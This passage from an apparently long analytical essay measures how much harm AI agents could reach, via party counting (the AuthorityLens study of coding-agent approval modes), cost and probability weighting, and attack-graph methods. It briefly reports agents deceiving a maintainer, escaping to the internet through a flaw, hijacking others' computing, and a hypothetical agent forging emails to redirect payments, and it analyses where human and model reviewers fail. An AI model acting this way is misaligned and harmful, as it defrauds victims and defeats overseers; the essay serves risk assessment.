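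However, the rule has to cover every route. If the manager confirmed only the clerk's changes, the Bookkeeper could still act alone, and a dishonest outsider would have a reason to concentrate on the Bookkeeper. The count also doesn't distinguish the Researcher from the Assistant, with or without the rule, because both need the same people to cooperate and differ only in how likely they are to get that cooperation.

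### AuthorityLens

*AuthorityLens*, from September 2026, is the best test of counting parties on real agents. It covers 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anomaly's OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. A configuration is a fixed choice of settings, such as whether the user must approve risky commands.

The researchers first listed 599 outcomes that an organisation might want to control. The largest groups concern files (146 outcomes), the environments in which programs run (107) and the development and delivery of software (99). Others involve identity and access, and business records. Each entry specifies a result rather than a method. For example, deploying an application counts only if the running application changes, so updating its code in a repository would not be enough.

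For each outcome *x*, the researchers looked for minimal coalitions, which are sets of parties who can together produce the outcome and none of whom can be left out. The parties may be people, agents or models that review an agent's requests. Let m(x) be the size of the smallest coalition for *x*. With X for the full list and X_C for the outcomes that some coalition can produce under configuration C, the two main measures are

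coverage: v = |X_C| / |X|

average required participation: m̄ = (sum of m(x) over all x in X_C) / |X_C|.

Codex has two modes that require approval for risky actions. In Ask the user approves them, and in Auto a reviewing model does. Both modes cover 597 outcomes. The agent can produce 318 of these alone and needs the reviewer for the other 279, so

v = 597/599 ≈ 0.997 and m̄ = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 ≈ 1.467.

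Full Access removes the review. Coverage rises by two outcomes, to all 599, but the agent can now produce every outcome alone, and m̄ falls to 1.000. Someone who looked only at coverage would conclude that Full Access made almost no difference.

| Configuration | One party | Two parties | Three parties | Not possible | Coverage | Average parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
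| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build, OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default, model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
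| Gemini Yolo, model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan, model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files with the ordinary editing tool, but it covers the same 537 outcomes as Build mode. In both modes, one party is enough for each outcome. The Plan agent can still run shell commands and delegate work to other agents that can run them too. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell and covers 76 outcomes instead of 552.

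Coverage is close to saturated. Eleven of the 13 configurations cover at least 89% of the list, largely because an agent that can run general commands can use them to do many other things. This small-scale saturation arises without any persuasion or payment. Average participation still varies considerably across the configurations. Gemini's six modes with a shell have identical coverage, but their average participation ranges from 1.013 to 2.837. If one of the 13 configurations is picked at random and each distinct value is treated as a label, coverage provides about 2.05 bits of information about which configuration was picked, and average participation provides about 3.18, out of a possible 3.70.

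The two numbers have to be read together because participation is an average over possible outcomes only. Gemini's Plan mode scores 1.092 and its Default mode scores 1.857, so Plan looks less restrained even though it can do far less. The average also doesn't distinguish Codex's Full Access from either OpenCode mode, since all three score 1.000.

### More agents, or more checks

*AuthorityLens* has a third measure, for the individual party. For each outcome, a party *p* scores one divided by the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes it, or zero if there is none. With d(p, x) for that size, the party's authority is

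a(p) = (1/|X|) × (sum of 1/d(p, x) over all x in X).

In Codex's Ask mode, the agent scores (318 + 279/2)/599 ≈ 0.764. The user scores 0.233 because they can only help with the 279 reviewed outcomes.

This measure distinguishes adding agents that can act alone from adding a party whose cooperation is needed, though both might pass for shared control. When Codex starts additional agents, each also scores 0.764, because each can do whatever the first one can. The company then has more parties who can cause harm, without any increase in how many must agree to it. Adding a reviewing model to Gemini's Yolo mode instead lowers the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because the agent then needs the reviewer for nearly every outcome.

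The measure would work badly for the company's Assistant. The clerk can change the bank details without help, so no minimal coalition for that outcome includes the Assistant, and its score would be zero. The Researcher and the Summariser would also score zero. *AuthorityLens* counts the parties whose actions or decisions the outcome requires. This suits coding agents that run commands themselves, but it leaves out any party that only persuades someone who has the power to cause the outcome.

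### How much a required approval is worth

Counting a reviewer as one party assumes that the reviewer might refuse. *AuthorityLens* does not test this assumption. The researchers supplied each approval as an input and recorded whether the action then went through. The results therefore show whose agreement an agent needs, but not how hard it is to get. A reviewer who can be persuaded counts the same as one who can't, even though they differ in how likely they are to approve.

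A second reviewer may also add less protection if both reviewers make the same mistakes. The company's manager might confirm a change because the clerk has entered it, and the clerk might have entered it because of the Assistant's forged email. The count would be three, but stopping the change would depend on one person noticing the forgery. The same problem could arise with model reviewers, especially if the agent and the reviewer run on similar models and misread text in the same way. *AuthorityLens* counts every reviewer as a separate party, however independent or diligent. Codex's Ask and Auto therefore get identical results, although a person reviews the requests in Ask and a model reviews them in Auto.

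A reviewer can also bring new risks. Codex's reviewing model takes away some of the main agent's authority to act alone, but it is itself an agent that can inspect files and run some operations. *AuthorityLens* found that it could produce 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself. Most of these (104) only involved reading information, but 27 changed the state of the system.

Users may also approve requests out of habit. *AuthorityLens* cites Anthropic's finding that people accept most of the permission prompts they see, which may be sensible, since most requests are harmless. But in Gemini's Default mode the user has to confirm actions for 473 of the 552 possible outcomes, and a user who confirms actions all day is probably less likely to notice one that should be refused. If so, each approval may protect users least in the modes that require confirmation for the most outcomes.

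The count is still useful because it records requirements such as approval. The maintainer who refused the change from AISI's agent could protect the project's users only because the change needed approval. It is safest to read the count as a maximum. If an outcome needs three parties, at most two people or programs other than the agent can prevent it, and there may in effect be only one or none.

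### Outcomes that nobody listed

*AuthorityLens* needs a fixed list of outcomes because no assessor could check everything a general-purpose agent might do. But an agent that can cause 76 of the 599 listed outcomes might also be able to cause hundreds of others that the researchers didn't think of. The listed outcomes also count equally, though *AuthorityLens* notes that an organisation could weight them differently.

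A related problem is that the researchers may have overlooked a way to produce a listed outcome. The true coverage may then be higher than they reported, and the true number of required parties may be lower, so the agent looks safer than it is. A closure errs in the opposite direction, making an agent look less safe than it is. *AuthorityLens* supports each of its negative findings with an argument that excludes the known routes. This is reasonable for a particular version of a coding agent whose code the researchers can read, but nobody could construct such an argument for every stranger the Assistant might email.

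The limits matter less for comparing agents, because every configuration faced the same 599 outcomes under the same conditions. The fall from 1.467 to 1.000 in Codex is therefore informative even if the list is incomplete. The company could compare its four agents the same way with a much shorter list, perhaps 20 outcomes that its finance and security staff agreed on, and add to it after each incident.

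A company that writes its own list will mostly include harms to itself. Nobody's list would have included the security firm whose scanner ran Mythos 5's package, or the Modal customer whose computing OpenAI's agents took over. If an operator added a general entry such as "gains access to an outside organisation's systems", it would apply to every networked agent, because any of them might do that to somebody. The count of cooperating parties would also be low for each agent, because it often happens without anyone's deliberate help.

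## Weighting reach by cost

A count of parties is the same whether each person agrees at once or takes months to win over. Prices can record the difference. Suppose each way of bringing about an outcome has a total cost in money, time or effort. The cost of outcome *x* for agent A is the least total cost of any way A has to bring it about. Cost-weighted reach at budget B is the set of outcomes that cost A at most B:

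Reach(A, B) = {x : cost(A, x) ≤ B}.

The set of resources an agent can reach within a budget grows with that budget and, if every step has a finite cost, eventually equals the transitive closure. Anyone who says that an agent can reach everything is therefore assuming an unlimited budget.

Where each step depends only on the one before it, a shortest-path calculation finds the costs:

1. Give the agent itself a price of zero.
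2. Take every arrow from a node with a price to a node without one, and add the arrow's cost to the price of the node it starts from.
3. Find the lowest of these totals and make it the price of the node at the end of that arrow.
4. Repeat the last two steps until no arrows are left to consider or the lowest total exceeds the budget.

Reaching the clerk costs the Assistant $2, the price of one email. Reaching the supplier's bank details also costs $2, because the clerk changes them at no further cost to the Assistant. Reaching the contractor costs $150.

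The calculation underestimates the cost when an outcome needs several things at once. Suppose a manager also has to confirm the change, and approaching the manager costs $10. The Assistant needs both people, so the cost is $12. But the graph has an arrow from each person to the bank details, so the calculation uses only the cheaper path and returns $2.

### Privilege graphs and mean effort

Security researchers faced a version of the saturation problem in the 1990s and dealt with it by taking effort into account. Dacier and Deswarte published the privilege graph in 1994, and Abraham and Nair (2015), in *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs*, count it among the earliest mathematical models of a system's security. Each node in the graph is a set of privileges, such as those of one user. An arrow from X to Y means that someone with the privileges at X has a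 way to get those at Y.

One user may gain another's privileges through a flaw, such as a weak password, or through a legitimate feature. A Unix user can list trusted colleagues in a file called .rhosts, which lets them use most of that user's privileges without a password. If one user trusts a second, and the second trusts a third, the third can get the first user's privileges even if the first doesn't trust the third.

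Most real systems contain a path from an ordinary user to the most sensitive accounts, according to Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*. Anyone can guess any password with some luck, for example. Ortalo and colleagues therefore give each arrow a success rate λ, and assume that an attacker who spends effort *e* on it succeeds with probability

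P(e) = 1 − exp(−λe).

The average effort for that arrow is 1/λ. On a single path the averages add up to the mean effort to failure, or METF:

METF = 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λₙ.

A higher METF means better security. As with the closure, an attacker with unlimited effort always succeeds if a path exists.

Ortalo and colleagues consider the shortest path an unsatisfactory measure when there are several paths. To choose it, an attacker would have to know the whole graph in advance, which takes the very privileges the attacker is trying to get. Their attacker explores instead. From any point *k*,

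METFₖ = Eₖ + Σ Pₖᵢ × METFᵢ,

where Eₖ is the average effort until some attack from *k* succeeds, and Pₖᵢ is the chance that the first success leads to *i*. Eₖ is one divided by the sum of the rates of all the attacks available at *k*, and Pₖᵢ is the rate of the attack leading to *i*, multiplied by Eₖ.

*Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche, 1996) gives an example that measures attacks by the time they take. An ordinary user can get a particular colleague's privileges by a direct attack that takes a week on average. With every path included, the average falls to about 0.3 weeks, mainly because of a six-step route that an assessor with a depth limit of five would have missed.

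The formula for Eₖ works better for time than for money. An attacker can run several attacks at once, so adding a second attack with the same rate halves the expected wait. But each dollar can fund only one attack, so adding a second, equally expensive attack doesn't change the expected spending.

Ortalo and colleagues tested the method for 13 months on a network of more than a hundred workstations and about 700 users, rebuilding the graph every day. They sorted vulnerabilities into four levels of difficulty, each ten times harder than the one below, and described the assigned levels as "rather arbitrary". The shortest path changed only three times across the two targets they monitored, so it missed most changes in security. The measure they found most plausible assumes that the attacker remembers attacks not yet tried, but they could not compute it when there were many paths. For example,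 when a wrong permission on an important file gave nearly every user a path to the target, they could not compute this measure, and a simpler one rose, wrongly indicating that security had improved.

They recommended using such measures to follow one system over time rather than to rate separate systems. They did not expect to validate the numbers directly, because real attacks are too rare. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security Experimented in a Bank Organization*, Ortalo and Deswarte applied the method to a medium-size bank agency, a setting closer to the company's accounts department.

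### Attack trees and shared purchases

Attack trees can represent joint requirements. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces them to a 1991 proposal by Weiss. The attacker's goal is at the top and the basic steps are at the bottom. In between, an OR node needs any one of the nodes below it, and an AND node needs all of them. To find the least cost, an analyst works up from the bottom, taking the cost of the cheapest branch at each OR node and adding the costs of all the branches at each AND node. With the clerk and the manager under an AND node, this gives the correct $12.

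The bottom-up method goes wrong when one step serves several branches. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives an example in which an attacker must achieve both parts of a goal. The first part needs step *a*, which costs 3, or step *b*, which costs 2. The second part needs *b* or step *c*, which costs 4. The method chooses *b* both times and returns 2 + 2 = 4, but the attacker pays for *b* only once, so the right answer is 2. The method would also count $150 twice if one $150 contractor approached both the clerk and the manager.

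This error makes an agent look more limited than it is, which is the dangerous way for a risk assessment to be wrong. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the general problem with shared steps is NP-hard, so probably no method solves every large case quickly. A company with four agents can avoid this difficulty by listing all the combinations.

Reach at a given budget is also assessed one outcome at a time. If two outcomes cost $150 each and share no purchase, an agent with $200 can reach either one but cannot afford both. We then need to know how much harm the agent could do with its whole budget. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) show how to calculate this for attack trees in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*. One of their examples is a factory where production stops after a cyberattack, or after an intruder forces a door and bombs the production robot.

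| Attack | Cost | Damage ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Force the door | 2 | 10 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | 200 |
| Cyberattack and force the door | 3 | 210 |
| Force the door and place the bomb | 5 | 310 |

An attacker with a budget of 1 can do about two-thirds of the damage possible with a budget of 5. Damage counts even when the attack falls short of its goal, as when an intruder breaks the door but gets no further. Similarly, AISI's agent deceived people while trying unsuccessfully to get its code accepted. Finding the most damaging attack for a given budget is NP-complete, even in the simplest version of the problem.

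### Pricing flaws that nobody has found

Some steps need a software flaw that nobody has yet discovered, and an assessor can hardly estimate its price. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) instead scores a network by the smallest number of distinct unknown flaws that an attacker would need. A flaw that the attacker uses twice counts once, so the score doesn't double-count shared purchases.

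In their example, an outsider wants full control of an inner machine. An outer machine runs a web service and a remote-login service, and the inner machine runs the same remote-login service behind a firewall. None of this software has a known flaw, so the network passes an ordinary reachability check whether the outer machine accepts logins from anywhere or only from listed addresses. The number of unknown flaws the attacker needs does differ. If the outer machine accepts logins from anywhere, one flaw in the login service is enough, because the attacker can use it on both machines. If it accepts them only from listed addresses, the attacker needs at least two flaws.

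Computing the score is NP-hard in general, but it is feasible to check whether compromising a network takes more than a small fixed number of flaws. An assessor setting a tier may need only that check.

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through one unknown flaw in the package store, so the intended set-up would have scored at most one. Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to have several unknown flaws available at once. That assumption is weaker when the attacker is an agent that can search for flaws itself. They suggest requiring a higher score when more unknown flaws are available, and an operator could do the same for a model that is good at finding them.

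### Least cost and expected cost

The Assistant and the Researcher each spend $2 per attempt to persuade the clerk. Either might succeed on the first attempt, so the minimum cost of changing the bank details is $2 for each.

The expected cost of succeeding includes the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p* regardless of earlier attempts, an agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed, so the expected cost is *c*/*p*.

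| Agent and route | Least cost | Expected spending until success |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper, directly | About $0 | About $0 |
| Assistant, by email | $2 | $2 / 0.05 = $40 |
| Assistant, through a contractor | $150 | $150 / (0.8 × 0.1) = $1,875 |
| Researcher, by contact form | $2 | $2 / 0.01 = $200 |
| Summariser, through its summaries | No figure | No figure |

The contractor figure assumes that the Assistant pays $150 for every attempt, even when the hire falls through. If it paid only for completed hires, the figure would be $1,500.

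The Assistant and the Researcher have the same least cost, but the Assistant's expected cost is one-fifth of the Researcher's. If the Researcher's attempts cost $1 each, the two measures would rank the agents in opposite orders. The Researcher's least cost would be half the Assistant's, but its expected cost would be $100, compared with $40 for the Assistant.

The choice of measure also affects whether the Assistant's payment card matters. As long as the Assistant can email the clerk, hiring a contractor is the worse route on both measures, so the card adds nothing to its reach for this outcome. If the company blocks that email, the least cost is $150, within the card's $200 limit, but the expected cost is more than nine times the limit.

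If an outcome's least cost exceeds an agent's budget, the agent can't bring it about with that budget, provided that the graph is complete and no price in it is too high. But least cost saturates almost as easily as the closure. Any message might succeed the first time, so for every agent that can write to the clerk, the least cost is roughly the price of one message. Expected cost separates these agents, but it can't rule an outcome out, because an agent with $2 might get lucky and succeed for less than the expected cost.

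### Where the prices could come from

A company can find some prices easily. It can ask contractors for quotes, look up what cloud providers charge for computing, and check whether an online service charges for accounts. The company's own bills show what each agent costs to run. The Researcher has no payment card, so its $2 per attempt must be a running cost that the company pays.

Many steps need skilled work, and an agent may do that work itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how difficult that work can be with a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly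 every seven months since 2019. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. An assessor therefore can't use the chart to show that a break-in requiring 40 hours of skilled work is beyond a frontier model.

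Shorter measurements are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human times could lower frontier 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The human experts were also new to each task, so someone who already knew the system might finish much faster.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The data help somewhat in estimating how hard a break-in would be for an agent, but they don't cover tasks such as persuading a clerk.

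A horizon measures difficulty and has to be converted into a cost. Multiplying the human time by a wage gives $800 for an eight-hour task at $100 an hour. A hired person might charge that much, but an agent may do the same work for much less. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, capped AI spending on each task at a fraction of the human cost. Even with a cap of one thirty-second, or $25 for the $800 task, horizons doubled about every three months. An assessor who priced every step at human wages could therefore overstate the agent's costs by a factor of 30.

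In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord objects that time-horizon charts leave out cost, and argues that hourly costs may be rising at the frontier. Redwood Research finds instead that the cost of AI relative to human work has not risen at successive models' horizons. Both follow tasks that get longer as models improve, but the company needs to know how the price of one fixed task changes. The results with capped spending suggest that this price can drop abruptly, from a specialist's fee to a small computing bill, when a model first becomes able to do the task.

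The price a human charges for a task may be a poor guide to even its rough difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. The METR note that reports this does not explain why. An average success rate can also be a poor basis for estimating expected cost. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so paying for more attempts would have helped only with the rest.

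The tenfold levels used by Ortalo and colleagues may be about as fine a scale as such prices justify. With bands of $10–$100 and $100–$1,000, the Assistant's $40 and the Researcher's $200 still fall in different bands, but an error by a factor of three could move the Assistant into the Researcher's band.

### Prices need a date

A cost estimate applies to a particular model at a particular time. If the company moves the Researcher to a better model, its permissions stay the same, but its messages may become more persuasive and its expected cost may fall. A tier based on cost therefore has to name the model and the date.

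Security scores for known flaws already change with time. Abraham and Nair compare two Java flaws with basic exploitability scores of 10 and 8.6. Nobody had published working attack code for the first, so its current score was 8.5. Attack code for the second was widely available, so its score stayed at 8.6, making it the more exploitable flaw. If someone published code for the first, it would rank higher again, even if a company's systems hadn't changed.

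The company can allow a margin for falling prices. If prices halve every *h* months and the next review is *t* months away, an outcome must cost at least

B × 2^(t/h)

today to stay above budget B until then. With a $200 budget, a review in 12 months and an assumed halving time of four months, the threshold is $200 × 2³ = $1,600. The Assistant's contractor route would pass at $1,875 and fail at $1,500, so the result would depend on whether it had to pay for hires that fell through.

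No safety margin can cover a model that suddenly makes a step easy, so the company should also reassess each agent whenever its model changes or a new public model makes outside help cheaper.

### Budgets that agents can escape

An agent that can make money can spend more than its starting budget. If an outcome costs it $50 and brings in $80, and it can repeat this indefinitely, it can eventually pay for anything with a finite price, so its reach is the closure again. The protected outcome might itself bring in money. If the Assistant persuaded the clerk to replace a supplier's bank details with those of an account it could draw on, a $2 email might bring in thousands of dollars. An assessor can account for this by adding possible gains to the budget and recalculating until nothing changes. This treats every gain as certain, although Mythos 5's attempts to get money for a phone number failed.

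A hard spending cap is the most direct reply. The card issuer can decline payments beyond $200 whatever the Assistant does, and the company can send any income to an account that the Assistant can't draw on. But a cap on each agent isn't enough if there are many agents. At $200 each, 700 agents, about the number that attacked Hugging Face, would have $140,000 between them. The cap has to cover all the company's agents together and include computing as well as purchases.

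A cap also doesn't limit other people's losses, because these don't count against the agent's budget. They include losses to the Modal customer whose computing OpenAI's agents took over, the security company whose scanner ran Mythos 5's package, and volunteers who spend time answering an agent's questions. These losses matter in judging the harm, but an assessor who added them to the agent's own costs would make the most harmful outcomes look the hardest to reach.

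Stolen resources and free help therefore need their own costs, based on what the agent spends to get them. For a stolen credential, the cost might be the computing needed to find one in public datasets. These costs can be very low, and the company can do little to raise them outside its own systems.

Inside the company, limiting the Assistant's actions can work when limiting its spending doesn't. Each email it sends adds $2 in running costs, which a limit on its card would not restrict. If the company let it send the clerk at most ten emails a month, the Assistant could spend only $20 a month on this route, half the $40 it needs on average. Any of the ten emails might still succeed.

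## Weighting reach by probability

Probability-weighted reach is the chance that an agent brings about each outcome, under a stated model of its attempts. The model must specify which routes the agent uses, how often it tries each one and when it gives up. For example, if each email has a 5% chance of getting the bank details changed, and the clerk judges each one independently, ten emails give the Assistant a 40% chance of success (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

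Unlike the closure, this measure distinguishes a one-in-a-million outcome from a nearly certain one. It excludes an outcome only if its probability is exactly zero, which an assessor can usually establish only by showing that no path exists.

### Trying and succeeding

Suppose the probability that an agent tries to bring about an outcome is *t*, and the probability that it succeeds if it tries is *s*. The probability that it tries and succeeds is then *t* × *s*. Either *s* or *t* × *s* might appear in an assessment as "the chance of a change to the bank details", but ranking agents by one can give a different order from ranking them by the other.

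The Bookkeeper has write access, so its chance of succeeding if it tries, *s*, is close to 1, while the Assistant's is 0.05 for a single email. Assume that in a given month the Bookkeeper has a 0.001 chance of trying to make an improper change and the Assistant has a 0.04 chance. The Bookkeeper's chance of trying and succeeding is then about 0.001, and the Assistant's is 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002. The Assistant is therefore about twice as likely to cause the change, even though the Bookkeeper is about 20 times as likely to succeed if it tries.

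Whether to use *s* or *t* × *s* depends on the threat. An outsider who hijacks an agent with hostile instructions can make it try, whatever it would have done otherwise, so the company needs to know *s*. For misconduct that starts with the agent itself, *t* × *s* is better. All the chances of success in the company's table are values of *s*.

### Along a route and across routes

To find the chance that a whole route works, an assessor multiplies the chances of its steps, each given that the earlier steps have succeeded:

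P(route) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The Assistant's contractor route has a 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 chance of succeeding. Long routes become unreliable even if every step is likely to succeed. An agent that completes each of 32 steps 96% of the time finishes the whole sequence only 27% of the time.

When an agent can use several routes, the assessor multiplies their chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. If the Assistant makes one attempt by email and one through a contractor, its chance is

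1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.08) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.126.

One attempt by the Researcher succeeds with probability 0.01. Both agents were a "maybe" under the closure and had the same least cost, but the probabilities differ by a factor of more than 12.

The calculation for the Assistant assumes that the two routes fail independently, which is doubtful because both end with the same clerk. A clerk who has just refused a suspicious email may be on guard when the contractor calls. Without assuming independence, the combined chance lies between 0.08, the chance of the likelier route alone, and 0.13, the sum of the two chances. The assumption makes only a modest difference here, but a much larger one when an agent tries many times.

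### Shared steps and cycles

Each uncertain arrow either works or is broken, and the agent has a closure for each combination of working and broken arrows. In any graph, the agent's exact chance of reaching an outcome is the total probability of the combinations whose closure contains that outcome. Calculating it this way requires computing the closure for every combination, and 20 uncertain arrows have about a million combinations, while 100 have more than 10³⁰.

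A quicker method calculates each node's probability in turn from the probabilities of the nodes before it. The result can be wrong when two routes share an earlier step, because the method treats that step as if it succeeded or failed independently on each route. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the quick method returns 0.7795 and the right answer is 0.7104. In the paper's tests, an exact method took about as long on a graph of 24 nodes as the paper's own approximate method took on one of 11,500.

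Cycles also make the probabilities harder to calculate. In Matthews and colleagues' example network, an attacker who controls the web server can use it to take over staff workstations, and an attacker on a workstation can attack the web server. The node-by-node method can't calculate either machine's probability, because each depends on the other. Deleting one of the arrows breaks the cycle, but it may also remove a real route, since the attacker could get into either machine first.

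Matthews and colleagues keep every arrow and let each node contribute only once to the calculation for any other node. They reason that an attacker gains nothing by returning to a machine they already control. On graphs without cycles small enough to check, their results differed from the exact ones by 0.011 on average. A graph of 15,000 nodes took about 155 minutes in the worst case.

Simulation can also estimate the probability. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer randomly sets each arrow to work or fail, then computes the closure. The estimate is the share of rounds in which the agent reaches the outcome. Cycles don't matter because the closure already handles them. For a chance near 0.126, the estimate would usually be within 0.007 of the right answer. For a chance of one in a million, the agent would probably not reach the outcome in any of the 10,000 rounds.

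### A hundred emails to one clerk

If the Assistant makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The Researcher's chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. With more attempts, every chance above zero approaches 100%, so the measure again gives all the agents the same label.

Some models assume in their design that an attacker will eventually reach the goal. In Abraham and Nair's model, the attacker moves between flaws until reaching the goal, and the chance of moving to a flaw is its exploitability score divided by the total for all the available flaws. These chances add up to 1, so some attack always succeeds. They would stay the same if every flaw became half as easy to exploit.

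However, a clerk doesn't decide at random each time. Suppose that one clerk in ten accepts improper requests half the time and the other nine never accept them. If the company doesn't know which kind it employs, a single attempt still has a 5% chance of success (0.1 × 0.5), but repeated attempts can't raise the chance of success above 10%.

| Emails to the same clerk | Chance if every attempt is independent | Chance if one clerk in ten is persuadable |
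|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10% |

In the second case, each refusal is evidence that the clerk belongs to the majority who never accept. After five refusals, the chance that the next email works has fallen from 5% to about 0.2%.

Testers can't distinguish the two cases from a success rate for single attempts. They would have to approach the same people repeatedly. Even then the ceiling might not hold, since an agent can learn from a refusal and try again with a better story or a new identity.

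If the Assistant instead sends one email to each of 100 clerks at unrelated companies, independence is a much more reasonable assumption, and the chance that at least one complies is 99.4% in both cases. If one clerk in ten is persuadable, the Assistant will therefore almost certainly persuade at least one, but its chance of persuading any particular clerk is at most 10%.

### When chains of people keep growing

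The objection that networked agents reach everything relies on long chains, in which each person or program an agent wins over helps it win over others. Whether such chains spread depends on how many others each person or program helps win over.

Suppose that every party has 20 contacts and wins over each of them with a probability of 4%. Each party then brings in 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 others on average. Those bring in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so on, so the expected total is

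0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 parties.

At 6%, each party brings in an average of 1.2 others, so the expected total passes 31 parties after ten steps and grows without limit in the model. The threshold for this growth is 5%, at which the average is exactly one.

These totals are averages. At 6%, about two-thirds of chains still die out, and the average grows because the remaining third keep expanding. An assessor is also unlikely to know the success rate precisely enough to apply the threshold, since estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent trials.

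The general condition uses a matrix W, a square table in which W_ij is the chance that party *i*, once won over, wins over party *j*. Multiplying W by itself gives the expected number of successful two-step chains between each pair of parties, W³ gives the number of three-step chains, and so on. The total over chains of every length is

W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. This total is finite exactly when the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1. That eigenvalue is the factor by which the expected number of chains grows per step in the long run. When every party has 20 contacts with success rate *p*, it equals 20*p*, which is 0.8 in the first example and 1.2 in the second.

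Below the threshold, the expected reach stays finite however many steps the analyst allows, which answers the objection better than an arbitrary limit on depth. A value above 1 is less conclusive, because the sum counts chains rather than people and so counts a person again each time a chain returns to them. Real spreading also slows as it runs out of new people.

Real networks are also uneven. One person with 2,500 contacts, each linked with a probability of 4% in each direction, is enough to raise the largest eigenvalue to 2, even if everyone else has few contacts. An assessor who used the average number of contacts would miss this.

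### Ransomware in a company network

Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, apply weighted matrices to computers. They wanted to improve on ordinary reachability, which treats a connection that gives control of a machine the same as one that only passes queries to a database.

The graph has an arrow from one machine to another when the network permits a connection and a service is listening for it. Each service has a "pivot potential", the assumed chance that an attacker can use it to get further. Remote desktop access might have a pivot potential of 0.9 and a standard database port 0.2. The method assumes the first connection always succeeds and applies pivot potentials from the second step. It multiplies the chances along each route and combines different routes as if they were independent.

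One of the paper's examples is a network with a web server, an application server and a database. After two steps, an attacker who starts at the web server has a 0.3 chance of taking the database. Averaged over all pairs of different machines, the chance that an attacker who starts at one takes the other is 0.55. Counting the starting machine, an attack takes 70% of the network on average.

Each further pass of the method combines the previous result with the same routes again, as if they were new. This flaw brings saturation back. In the example, a third pass raises the chance of taking the database from 0.3 to 0.51, although no three-step route leads there. With more passes, the chance approaches 1 for every reachable machine. Tyagi and Murugesan also give an upper bound on the chance, which applies when the largest eigenvalue is below 1. For this network the bound is about 0.37, which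 the third pass already exceeds.

In another example, they multiply 0.1 by 0.2 to get a 0.02 chance of reaching a database, but by their own rule the first step is certain, so the answer should be 0.2. That tenfold difference could easily change a machine's priority.

They acknowledge that routes may not be independent, for example when several depend on one stolen credential, and suggest using only the most likely route when that happens. This gives a lower bound on the attacker's chance of success, so it can understate the risk, although they call it a "conservative bound". Their detailed evidence consists of small invented networks and a qualitative observation from one company, where remote desktop connections joined nearly every pair of machines and a specialised application's connections joined very few. This evidence supports giving services different weights, but it doesn't test the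 weights themselves.

### The Ukrainian power grid

More recently, Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the December 2015 attack in which hackers cut power to up to 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, they modelled a network like the one attacked, using two methods developed separately at Aalto University and the defence company Lockheed Martin. The utility's configuration was not public, so they made assumptions about its hardware and software.

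Aalto's method turns published scores for how easily attackers can exploit each flaw into probabilities. It divides each score by the maximum possible score and combines the flaws in a program as if they were independent attempts:

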